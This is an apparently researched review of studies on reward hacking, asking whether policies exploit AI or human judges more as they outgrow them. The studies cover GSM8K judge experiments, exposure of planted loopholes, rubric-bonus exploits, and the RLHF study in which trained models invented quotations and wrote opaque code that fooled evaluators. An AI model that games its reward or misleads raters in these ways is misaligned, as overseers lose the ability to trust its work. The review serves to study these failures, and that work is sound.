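Another could describe it as a gap effect of 4, which able policies partly offset by earning approval honestly:

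E = a + 4(P − R) − 3P.

The two formulas give the same exploitation for every possible pairing, so more data would not settle which analyst is right.

Data can only test restrictions on the coefficients, namely b = c for a pure gap effect and b = 0 for a pure judge effect. The second is easier to check because it holds in any units, whereas the first depends on the units chosen. If an experimenter doubled every judge's score, c would halve, and a true gap effect would no longer give b = c. Since policy accuracy and judge AUC have no common scale, the firmest prediction of the gap account is that b is positive and not negligible compared with c.

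### Twelve pairings on school mathematics

Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, against eight judges on GSM8K. Before training, the policies solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. He used four judges with both policies: Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a Llama model with 3 billion. He used three others with the smaller policy only and one with the larger only, which makes 12 pairings. He ran each pairing two to four times. The judges saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict without writing their reasoning. The more strongly a judge favoured "yes", the higher the reward.

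In all 11 pairings where Wang logged how often the judge accepted held-out answers, the judge accepted more of them after training. Under the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, for example, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91%. Average accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any pairing, and under one judge it fell from 33% to 2%. Based on the gold-reward control, Wang can attribute this lack of progress to the judges only for the larger policy.

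The policies' randomly sampled answers became more accurate during training in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case rising from 51% correct to 74%. This was a misleading sign of progress, because the policies were mostly learning to sample the answer they already considered most likely. When Wang checked four of these pairings by always taking the likeliest next word, he found no detectable change in accuracy. The same thing happened early in the runs that rewarded correct answers.

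The table shows the eight pairings of the two policies with the judges they shared. The judge's lead is Wang's measure of the capability gap, positive when the judge is more capable than the policy. Onset is the step at which the fooled fraction h reached 0.3.

| Judge | Policy | Judge's AUC | Judge's lead | Onset (step) | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 1.8 | 14.0 | 0.98 |
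| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.3 | 17.0 | 0.97 |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 1.9 | 18.7 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.4 | 34.4 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 2.4 | 17.4 | 0.82 |
| Qwen 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 1.0 | 22.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 2.7 | 49.4 | 0.37 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 0.41 |

Before he trained any policy with the 3-billion Qwen judge, Wang chose two comparisons in which the accounts disagree. He calls them equal-gap pairs, although the leads are only roughly similar. The first sets the smaller policy with the 3-billion judge against the larger policy with the 7-billion judge. The judge's lead in the first pairing is

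logit(0.844) − logit(0.33) = 1.69 + 0.71 = 2.40,

and in the second it is

logit(0.873) − logit(0.61) = 1.93 − 0.45 = 1.48,

or 1.49 in Wang's unrounded figures. The 3-billion judge is further ahead of its policy, so the gap account predicts that exploitation should start no earlier there and go no deeper. The judge account predicts the opposite, because the 3-billion judge is the worse judge.

The judge account was right. Exploitation of the 3-billion judge reached h = 0.3 at step 17 instead of step 45, and its plateau was twice as high. At the threshold Wang had chosen, h = 0.5, exploitation began 3.5 times sooner, at about step 26 instead of step 90. The second comparison was between the smaller policy with the 1.5-billion judge and the larger policy with the 3-billion judge. In the first pairing, the judge's lead was again larger (1.8 against 1.0), and exploitation again started sooner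 and reached a higher plateau.

### The same judge with a stronger policy

Pairs of rows with the same judge give a direct estimate of b. If the gap account is right, the larger policy should exploit each judge sooner and more deeply. Under three of the four judges, it started exploiting the judge later, and its plateau was the same or lower. Under the 7-billion judge, it started only slightly earlier, and the two policies' plateaus were equal after Wang corrected for misread answers. The judges were also slightly worse at telling the larger policy's right answers from its wrong ones, which should have made exploitation easier. These results suggest that b is zero or slightly negative, much as Gao and colleagues' comparison of two policy sizes did.

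Changing the judge had a much larger effect than changing the policy. Replacing the 7-billion judge with the 1.5-billion one lowered the logit of the judge's AUC by about 1.0 and raised the smaller policy's plateau from 0.37 to 0.98. Switching to the larger policy raised the logit of accuracy by about 1.2. If b equalled c on this scale, switching policies should have raised the plateau under the 7-billion judge by at least as much, but it had no effect. A defender of the gap account would have to argue that the difference between solving 33% and 61% of the problems is tiny compared with the difference between the two judges.

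One planned analysis gave a different result. At the 0.5 threshold, the larger policy exploited the 7-billion-parameter judge sooner, at about step 90 compared with an estimated step 192 for the smaller policy. Under the rule Wang had written in advance, this counted as an effect of the policy under the strong judge only. He rejects that interpretation, overruling his own test, but his reasons are good. Three of the smaller policy's four runs never reached 0.5, so the estimate depends heavily on small fluctuations. The difference also disappears at the 0.3 threshold, a comparison he had planned, and in the plateaus, which he added later.

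The statistical evidence from all 12 pairings is weaker than the comparisons suggest. Wang used Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). A higher AUC went with a lower plateau (−0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between plateau and the judge's lead was −0.30, and its interval included zero. But the interval for the difference between these correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so Wang concludes that he cannot formally separate the accounts with these data. For onset, neither correlation was clearly different from zero.

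This follows from the identification problem, because for any one policy the judge's lead is the logit of AUC minus a constant, so lead and AUC rank the judges identically. They can disagree only in comparisons between policies, and Wang had two policies. Adding policies would therefore do much more to separate the accounts than adding judges.

AUC also doesn't fully measure what makes a judge hard to exploit. The 3-billion Llama judge had almost the same AUC as the 1.5-billion Qwen judge, but its plateau with the smaller policy matched that of the 3-billion Qwen judge. Three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters had plateaus of 0.37, 0.67 and 0.85 with the same policy. Within each family, the larger judge did better.

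Wang looked for a better predictor by comparing eight candidates on the first eight pairings. The best, which mostly reflects how widely a judge spreads its scores, correlated at 0.95 with the plateau, compared with 0.76 for AUC. He then recorded his choice and tested it on three new judges. AUC ranked all three correctly, while the new predictor put only two of the three pairs of judges in the right order. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is better, since random guessing would rank them correctly one time in six.

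A stronger policy may have made so little difference because exploiting the judge required no skill that the smaller policy lacked. The exploits were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger policy correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28 but added them to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted the answer. Of 220 accepted answers from 11 pairings, 127 first went wrong in the plan of the solution and 54 in the arithmetic. Both policies made mistakes like these before training, and the judges already accepted some of them.

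### Judges weaker than the policy

The pessimists' forecast concerns raters that the policy has surpassed, and Wang provides little evidence about them. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the judge had at least as many parameters as the policy. The exception was the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, which still solved almost as many problems as the larger policy it judged.

With the same policy, exploitation of the small judge and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge began at almost the same step (18 and 17) and reached almost the same plateau (0.98 and 0.97). At the higher threshold, exploitation of the small judge began later. These results don't support a gap effect, but they are only weak evidence against one, because the small judge had a slightly higher AUC, came from a different family and used a different prompt format, and because a plateau of 0.97 left almost no room for deeper exploitation.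 Wang had written in advance that this pairing could not show which account was right.

He had first tried a judge with 0.5 billion parameters from the policy's model family, but rejected it because its AUC on the policy's answers was 0.58, below his minimum of 0.60. Such a minimum makes sense when choosing a source of reward, but it excludes the judges that are weakest relative to the policy. Kenton and colleagues did train against a judge weaker than their policy, and weakened it further, but they used only one policy, so they could not distinguish between the accounts either.

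The models in Wang's study are also small by 2026 standards, and he trained them on one easy task with one recipe. His two policies have at most 1.5 billion parameters, so the study could have missed a threshold effect, like those in the traffic simulator, that appears only in larger models. Wang is the only author, and an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, wrote the code, ran the training, computed the statistics and drafted the paper under his direction. He reports checking the numbers and reading every sampled answer. He also wrote a plan before each of seven stages and lists his departures from the plans, but he added the correlations across all 12 pairings afterwards. The project used about 67 hours of GPU time, so another group could repeat it with little compute.

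### Creative writing with larger models

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied larger models on a task without checkable answers. They trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write short stories, using judges from the same family with 0.6 to 14 billion. Their gold evaluator was a 32-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to prefer the story with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the smaller judges on its preferences. Some judges gave a verdict immediately, and others reasoned first.

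During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and the update made that story more likely. The gold evaluator compared the resulting stories, and the researchers converted its choices to Elo ratings. They tested eight combinations of sizes, pairing a 4-billion-parameter policy with five sizes of judge and a 4-billion-parameter judge with four sizes of policy, and counting the pair of 4-billion models once. They ran each combination with both kinds of judge.

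Among judges that answered without reasoning first, larger ones gave better results even when they were already larger than the policy. The 4-billion-parameter policy's five best checkpoints had an average gold rating of 1467 under a judge of the same size, 1513 under the 8-billion judge and 1630 under the 14-billion one. Among reasoning judges, however, the 8-billion one was slightly better than the 14-billion one. A judge therefore isn't good enough just because it matches the policy. This is consistent with both accounts, because a better judge also makes the gap more negative.

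The researchers also fitted a formula with separate terms for policy size and judge size, much like the equation used here. For judges that answered at once, each doubling of policy size added 176 points to the average gold rating, and each doubling of judge size added 136. But the formula models story quality rather than exploitation. A larger policy writes better stories under almost any judge, so we can't infer the sign of b from the positive coefficient on policy size. The formula also has six coefficients, fitted to only 16 training runs.

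The timing of the decline is more relevant. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, gold quality peaked near step 130 for the 8-billion policy and near step 320 for the 4-billion one. The two smaller policies peaked near the end of the record, which ran to about step 460. The gap account predicts this order, and the policy that declined first was the only one larger than its judge. For the 4-billion policy, the judge's ratings kept rising after step 320 while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501 on a separately fitted scale. These results are the best evidence for a positive b in any of these experiments.

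In an important exception, the 8-billion-parameter policy improved until step 450 and reached the highest gold rating of any run when the 4-billion-parameter judge gave its verdict without reasoning. The policy and the sizes were the same in both cases, but only the reasoning judge produced an early decline. Raychev and colleagues had trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so either the judge's reasoning or its training could explain the difference.

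A larger policy may also learn more in each step. It would then reach both its peak and its decline sooner, without otherwise being better at exploitation. Using KL divergence instead of steps to measure when the decline begins could test this, but the researchers could not fully reconstruct how the surviving KL records had been processed, and do not rely on them. They ran each combination once, so chance could account for some of the differences in timing.

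The experiment also shows how hard it is to choose a value for R. At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold evaluator on a fixed set of stories more often than judges that answered at once, but the latter produced the higher peak in seven of the eight combinations. Within the training of a single judge, an intermediate version with 79.2% agreement also trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. An experimenter who used this agreement to measure the judge's ability would conclude from such comparisons that better judges train worse policies.

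The choice of gold evaluator may partly explain why judges that answered at once did better in Raychev and colleagues' study, while Liu and colleagues found the opposite. Raychev and colleagues' gold evaluator also answered at once, whereas Liu and colleagues' gold evaluator reasoned, and the successful judges had copied its reasoning. Both studies may therefore partly measure how closely a judge resembles the gold evaluator, as Raychev and colleagues acknowledge. When they asked a larger model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it preferred those from the judges that answered at once in only 42 cases.

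When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters and the judge did not reason, 94% of the policy's stories at its best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold evaluator could not detect this repetition across prompts because it read only two stories at a time. If it also missed other weaknesses, quality may have peaked earlier than its ratings suggest, and some of the 8-billion-parameter policy's long improvement may not have been real.

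### Which loopholes a policy finds

P and R summarise general ability, but a policy exploits a judge through particular outputs. It has to produce a bad output, and the judge has to accept it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this to predict exploitation before training. They define the exposure of a loophole as

exposure = N × p × FPR,

where N is the number of answers per training step, p is the share of the untrained policy's answers that use the loophole, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. Exposure is thus the number of undeserved rewards that the loophole earns per step when training starts. They expected policies to exploit the loophole with the highest exposure first.

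Their judges compared answers to mathematics problems with a reference answer. Some of the judges accepted outputs that contained no answer, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:", even though having a reference should make judging easy. The policy was a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Only 19 of its 174,760 answers matched any of 14 known patterns of this kind, so the researchers planted the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on examples of them, at one of three doses. They rotated the doses between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how readily the judges accepted it.

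Exploitation developed in 12 of the 36 main runs and in none of the three control runs, which had no planted patterns. In all 12, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. In just 6 of them, this was also the pattern the judge accepted most readily, and in just 2 it was also the pattern the policy produced most often.

Six further runs tested the product directly by planting two patterns that pulled in opposite directions. In one of them, 2.13% of the policy's answers claimed authority, as in "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct", and the judge accepted 61% of such claims. Another 0.59% merely asserted that a proof existed, and the judge accepted 90% of those. With 256 answers per step, the exposures are

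256 × 0.0213 × 0.61 = 3.3 and 256 × 0.0059 × 0.90 = 1.4.

In four of the six runs, the policy exploited the first pattern, even though the judge was more lenient towards the second. In the other two, it exploited the less frequent pattern, because the judge accepted that pattern three times as often. In all six runs, exposure predicted which pattern the policy exploited.

Exposure also predicted the timing of onset. The two were roughly inversely proportional, so onset took about twice as long for a loophole with half the exposure. For the run with the claims of authority, Lyu and colleagues predicted onset at step 82, with a range from 44 to 153, and it came at step 60. Onset in the other five runs also fell within the predicted ranges, though in all six it came earlier than the central prediction.

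A judge's overall ability was a poor predictor of how easily it could be exploited. One judge, fine-tuned for checking answers, was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was tuned from. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, and the original model did so on only 13%. On hard problems, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. Size was also a poor predictor. A 35-billion-parameter judge accepted "{" on 85% of problems, while a specialised judge with half a billion parameters accepted each of the 14 patterns on at most 0.4%. The larger judge was far bigger than the policy and the smaller one was smaller than it, so a capability gap measured by size would predict the opposite result.

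Exposure predicts only the first loophole. In six runs a second loophole later spread, and each time the judge accepted it more readily than the first. This happens because the training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem. Once most of the answers use the first loophole, they are compared mainly with each other, so only a loophole with a higher acceptance rate can gain, provided the policy still produces it. How often the policy uses a loophole therefore matters most at the start, and the judge's leniency matters more later. This may explain why judge quality was more clearly related to the plateau than to the onset in Wang's data, although his policies exploited ordinary errors rather than planted phrases.

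### Loopholes that stay unused

A policy may also never find a loophole that the judge would reward. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026; not the Wang of the GSM8K study) planted weaknesses in the judge instead of the policy. A 27-billion-parameter judge scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria. A second judge then added a bonus for an irrelevant feature: certain words, blessing phrases, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy with each bonus on two tasks, following instructions and answering medical questions.

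The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between steps 68 and 478. It never exploited blessing phrases in the instruction task or the fixed format in the medical task. Wang and colleagues suggest that such outputs were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover that they earned the bonus, but they did not test this. The starting policy, the judging model and the size of the bonus were the same in all eight settings, so a difference in general ability between policy and judge cannot explain why the policy took 400 steps longer to find some loopholes than others, or why it never exploited two of them.

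Policies began exploiting features earlier if those features already tended to appear in good answers. In the first 60 steps, self-praise was less common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, and policies began to exploit it only after step 450 on both tasks. The three features that policies exploited before step 120 were about equally common in both kinds of answer. This may be because, before the bonus has much influence, training on the rubric makes a feature more common if it accompanies good work and less common if it does not. The evidence is only suggestive because there were just six cases.

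The policy's ability did limit how fast one exploit, the fixed format, spread. When the researchers asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. The format also spread most slowly after onset, taking about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. A stronger policy that could produce the format reliably would probably have exploited this bonus faster.

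These findings suggest how the policy's ability could matter even if the gap itself does not. In the exposure formula, ability acts through p, the frequency of outputs that the judge wrongly accepts. A stronger policy makes fewer arithmetic slips, so it gets less undeserved reward from them. But it may also get more from elaborate formats or subtle errors that a weaker policy would never produce. The sign of b would then depend on which loopholes the judge has.

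Ability also changes how much an undeserved reward is worth. In the algorithm that Lyu and colleagues used, the push towards an accepted answer in a group of eight is

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)),

where q is the share of the group that the judge accepts. If q is 0.2, the push is 1.9; if q is 0.65, it is 0.7. An exploit therefore counts for more when honest attempts usually fail. On problems that the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts, exploitation developed in 12 of 21 runs with planted patterns. On problems it had solved five to seven times, exploitation developed in none of 12. The two sets differed somewhat in their source as well as their difficulty, but the result agrees with the finding of Roth and colleagues that models cheat more in harder games.

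This mechanism could reconcile Wang's results with the pessimists' forecast. On GSM8K, both policies already made plenty of mistakes that the judges missed, so the larger policy's extra ability added few new ways to fool them. On tasks where only a strong policy can produce a convincing error, exploitation might be absent at first and then appear as policies improve. That would look like an effect of the capability gap, even if the cause were the policy's new ability to make such errors and not its lead over the judge. Lyu and colleagues could not determine which case is typical, because they used a single policy and set the frequency of each pattern by hand. Answering that would require measuring how often policies of increasing ability produce errors that a given judge accepts, before any training against that judge.

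## The human study of misleading answers and its failed replication

In nearly all the experiments, the rater has been a program or an AI judge, but pessimists worry mostly about human raters. The main study in which people judged a policy's outputs before and after feedback training is by Wen and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. They found that training led people to approve more wrong answers, though the answers hardly improved. Later researchers reviewed the code and found serious faults in the training. When they repaired one part of the training, they did not see the failure.

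### Two tasks and three training rewards

The first task used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Wen and colleagues kept two answers to each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined which answer was correct. The policy had to choose an answer and argue for it. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

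Both policies had 7 billion parameters. One was a Llama 2 model that the researchers had fine-tuned on example answers and arguments, and the other was a DeepSeek-Coder model fine-tuned on correct programs.

The question-answering policy was trained in two runs, each with a different reward model. One was a task-specific model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such questions, and the other was a general model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming policy was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between the evaluators themselves. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with their verdicts.

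The researchers hired 35 freelancers to judge the answers to the questions. All were native English speakers, and most were teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. Both groups had passed a trial round, in which the researchers dismissed ten of 45 freelancers and ten of 20 students, for example for agreeing blindly with the model or writing careless tests.

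The freelancers could see the passage and had three minutes per question, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Each group judged outputs for 250 questions without knowing which outputs came from before training and which from after. They rated their confidence that an output was correct from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

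### More approval and more mistakes

Correctness barely increased in any of the three settings. Approval, the evaluators' overall error rate and their false-positive rate all rose.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Error rate before and after | False-positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
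| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the rise cannot be due to a change in which questions it failed. But the kind of mistake it made on those questions may have changed.

These figures also reveal what kind of mistakes the evaluators added. The error rate is the share of outputs wrongly approved plus the share wrongly rejected, and approval minus correctness is the first share minus the second. If correctness stayed exactly the same, the share of programs wrongly approved rose by

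(14.4 + 14.3)/2 ≈ 14 points,

and the share wrongly rejected did not change. With the general reward model, wrong approvals rose by about 8 points and wrong rejections fell by 1. With the task-specific one, wrong approvals rose by about 11 points, but wrong rejections rose too, by about 5. More persuasive arguments cannot easily explain that last figure, because they should have won approval for correct answers as well. In that setting the evaluators seem to have become worse at telling right from wrong in both directions. Their final error rate, 58.5%, is worse than they would have achieved by tossing a coin.

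The error rate rose for most evaluators (71% in the task-specific setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people did not produce these results. The programming result is the least certain statistically (p = 0.049), because only ten people took part. Evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy, 558 seconds against 540, and wrote slightly more tests.

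As a control, Wen and colleagues trained policies with the gold label as the reward and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. The rise in convincing errors therefore came from the flawed rewards, not from reinforcement learning in general.

### How wrong answers became convincing

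The researchers used the evaluators' explanations of their verdicts to work out what had changed. The policy invented evidence both before and after training, but the early inventions were sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. One question was about the effect of redirecting funds to open-access journals, and the policy argued for the wrong answer, that publishers would have more money. The trained policy supported this with what looked like quotations from the passage, full of figures, including a claim that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy. The evaluator agreed, citing the statistics, although a gain to the national economy does not show that publishers would have more money.

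The trained policy's arguments were also more consistent. Before training, they sometimes started out supporting one answer and ended up supporting the other, which evaluators noticed at once. After training, they supported the same answer throughout, and their logical errors became harder to spot.

In programming, the trained policy's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the original policy's wrong programs typically failed the first. The trained policy had no access to the evaluators' tests. It also wrote less readable code, with fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators could not follow the logic and had to rely on their tests. In one pair of wrong programs, the original policy's program passed 58.1% of the APPS tests, but its code was clear enough that an evaluator saw which condition it had missed. The trained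 policy's program passed only 32.6%, but the evaluator approved it after three tests.

The false-positive rate may have risen partly because obvious mistakes, such as the crashes described earlier, disappeared. One problem asks whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give everyone in a queue the right change. The original policy's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that there were any, and evaluators easily spotted this mistake. The trained policy's program included the check and passed five tests, but it was still wrong.

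### One dose

Wen and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not study evaluators of different abilities, and say it would be worth finding out how the results change with more or less capable people. They measured exploitation for only one policy and one group of raters on each task, so their results can't show how exploitation changes as the capability gap grows.

The three settings also do not represent three levels of the capability gap. The programming setting differs from the question-answering settings in its policy, task, reward and people. The two question-answering settings use different stand-ins for the rater but do not vary the rater. Their false-positive rates rose by 24.1 and 23.5 points, so the choice of stand-in made little difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. Other researchers have varied people's expertise, time or help, but did not train a policy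 at each level.

### Questions about a story nobody had shown the model

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an ICLR 2026 blog track article, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question whether the study shows the effects of ordinary feedback training at all. They had planned to extend it to AI feedback, and began by re-running the general-reward setting with the original code. As in the original, the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter for about 98% of its answers, A in some runs and B in others. The model that Wen and colleagues released from before reinforcement learning already chose B 88.5% of the time.

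Chandna and colleagues traced the problem to a limit on prompt length. The code kept 482 tokens, less than a tenth of an average passage, and dropped the rest. They asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the shortened ones lacked enough information to answer the question. This is only an estimate, but GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly from the full text, so it was capable of the task.

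The reward model had even less information, because it received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but none of the story. One question in the study was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, are robots or an alien race. They are robots, but the reward model had no way to determine this. It could only reward an argument for sounding like the arguments people had approved. The policy usually couldn't determine the answer either, so it could raise its reward only by making its guesses more convincing.

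The gold-label control still shows that the policy could learn to be more accurate when the reward depended on accuracy. If the control used the same shortened stories, the policy could improve somewhat without the full text, perhaps because the remaining 12–14% of questions were answerable or because wrong answers often sound less plausible. But the control does not show that an ordinary reward model would have led to convincing errors if it could have checked the arguments.

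### The repaired experiment

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. Llama 2 can read only 4,096 tokens, so they replaced it with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can read 128,000. They also rewrote the reward model's instructions and had the policy reason before answering, whereas the original policy had stated its answer first.

The policy's accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original study it fell from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose. Chandna and colleagues define reward hacking as rising reward with falling accuracy, so by their definition reward hacking had disappeared.

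Since they had changed several things at once, they ran an ablation, which removes a change to see what it contributed. They kept the new model and instructions but shortened the policy's stories again and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the policy still did not reward hack.

| Model and instructions | Shortened story for the policy, none for the reward model | Full story for both |
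|---|---|---|
| Original (Llama 2) | Accuracy fell slightly as reward rose | Not tested |
| New (Llama 3.1) | Accuracy near chance, no reward hacking reported | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% |

The article attributes the original reward hacking entirely to the missing information, but the ablation contradicts this. In the first column, reward hacking disappears even though the information stays the same. The new model or the new instructions must therefore have made a difference, unless the small fall in accuracy in the original was due to chance. Chandna and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. They argue that the original result is fragile whichever change mattered, because it depends on an older model or on details of the instructions.

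One of the new instructions told the policy that an outside checker would mark each quotation as genuine or not, and the reward model's instructions explained what the marks meant. Invented quotations were among the trained policy's most effective tactics in the original study. If the checker also ran in the ablation, which was meant to handicap the reward model by withholding the story, the reward model could still have used the marks to penalise invented quotations.

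The ablation also looks less reassuring about evaluator exploitation, which can happen without a fall in accuracy. Chandna and colleagues say that the reward curves in their figures show only that the reward increased over training, which suggests that it increased in the ablation too. If so, the reward model was giving the policy's answers higher scores while their accuracy stayed close to chance. Chandna and colleagues could fairly report that the original pattern had disappeared, but the policy may still have been exploiting the reward model.

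### The original researchers' reply

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the reward model's flaws as intrinsic to the design. A reward model without the article was meant to imitate people who lack the time to check every answer against a long text. The researchers also pointed out that judges in earlier debate experiments could not read the passage, that shortening the input is common in popular training software, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They still call the behaviour unintended because they never instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such, but they accept that intention is a matter of degree.

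Chandna and colleagues reply that the judges in the debate experiments had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that the original paper mentions neither the missing story nor the shortened one. The omission matters because the paper claims to study a standard training method, in contrast to earlier work that used rewards designed to be hacked. It also reports that a method that detects a deliberately corrupted model almost perfectly was not much better than guessing on the paper's own model, and suggests that natural and planted deception may therefore differ. If the reward was flawed by design, the contrast with the earlier work is weaker.

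The reply is more convincing about the reward model than about the policy. Hurried raters do approve arguments they haven't checked, and a reward model trained on their verdicts would learn to do the same. But hiding most of the story from the policy doesn't imitate any human weakness, and it removes the honest way to earn the reward, which a developer who wanted correct answers would try to preserve.

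### What the critique leaves standing

Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three settings and recruited no human evaluators. Each run with full stories needed eight high-end graphics processors for about three days, close to the limit of their budget. They argue that a policy probably has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so if it doesn't exploit the reward model, it should not exploit people either. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Their repaired policy still got 28% of its answers wrong, and nobody knows how many of those a person with three minutes to check would have approved, so the false-positive rate could have risen even though accuracy improved by 23 points.

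The original human results also still stand, because the faults in the code do not make the policy's arguments less convincing to the people who read them. The evaluators, who had the full passage, approved 65–70% of the trained policy's wrong answers on questions it failed both times. The faults help explain why the policy learned to write such arguments, and they make it doubtful that ordinary training would teach them to the same extent.

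The programming result is the least affected. The study's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs, which would explain the less readable code without the model having learned to mislead evaluators. But they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect, and they did not repeat the training. The reward in this setting also had a flaw that closely resembled the evaluators' habit of running a few simple tests. The programming result's main weakness is the small number of evaluators.

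*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides separate evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48% over the model before training. On the Marketplace benchmark, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). These measures count kinds of language, so they do not show how often a rater accepted something false. The study again compares one model before and after training.

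### Missing information and missing ability

In the ablation, the newer model showed no reward hacking even when the full story was missing. This counts against reading the original and repaired experiments as an accidental dose-response test, in which a large information gap produced reward hacking and a small one did not. The full story clearly did affect how much the policy learned. With the newer model, accuracy was near chance without it and 72% with it.

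The experiments also did not vary the gap as this reading requires. In the original set-up, the policy received the first few hundred tokens of the story and the reward model received none. In the repaired set-up, both received the whole story. The difference between the two models was small in both cases, and the main change was in how much of the story each received. In the equation E = a + bP − cR, this corresponds to raising P and R together, which cannot separate b from c. The human evaluators had the whole passage, which was more information than the policy they were judging had.

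Lacking information is also a different problem from lacking ability. Even the most capable reader cannot say what the Belphins are without seeing the story, while an ordinary reader can if given the story and an hour. The rater who approved the zero-start program could see the whole program and still missed an error. Giving raters a missing document fixes a lack of information but not a lack of ability, and the pessimists' forecast is mainly about ability.

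Time limits blur the distinction. Most people need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, but the evaluators had three, so they had access to the information but could use only part of it. Their mistakes therefore do not show that the questions were too hard for them, especially since people without a time limit had supplied the correct answers.

By the most direct comparison, the policy was no more capable than its raters. Before training, it chose the right answer about 52% of the time, little better than guessing, while the evaluators judged its answers correctly 57–59% of the time. It learned to convince them even though it mostly did not know the answers and they could have looked them up. This suggests that feedback training can fail well before models surpass their raters, but it does not show that the failure grows once they do.

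Raters' lack of information could still support the pessimists' case. As models take on longer tasks, a rater with a fixed amount of time sees a smaller share of the evidence behind each verdict. Exploitation might then increase with the model's ability, even if the rater's skill at judging any single page kept pace. The original study includes one case of such a shortage, but neither it nor the repaired version varied how much of the evidence the human evaluators had time to read.

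## Varying human raters' expertise, time and AI assistance

Wen and colleagues did not vary their raters, so evidence on what better raters would catch has to come from other studies of how people's verdicts change with their knowledge, time and AI assistance. Much of this work belongs to scalable oversight, which is research on how people can supervise models that know more than they do.

### A model between novices and experts

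Testing human supervision of a model more capable than its supervisors requires someone else who can tell whether the supervision worked. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed a method called sandwiching, which uses a task on which the model's ability lies between those of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model, using any help except advice from the more capable group, whose judgments are used to check the results.

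For example, researchers could use feedback from software engineers to train a model to write short programs, then test whether people who cannot program can train an equally good one. Similarly, people who barely know French could train a model to translate into French. Cotra expected the novices to need models that explain technical terms, ways to divide a problem among many people, and practice at judging.

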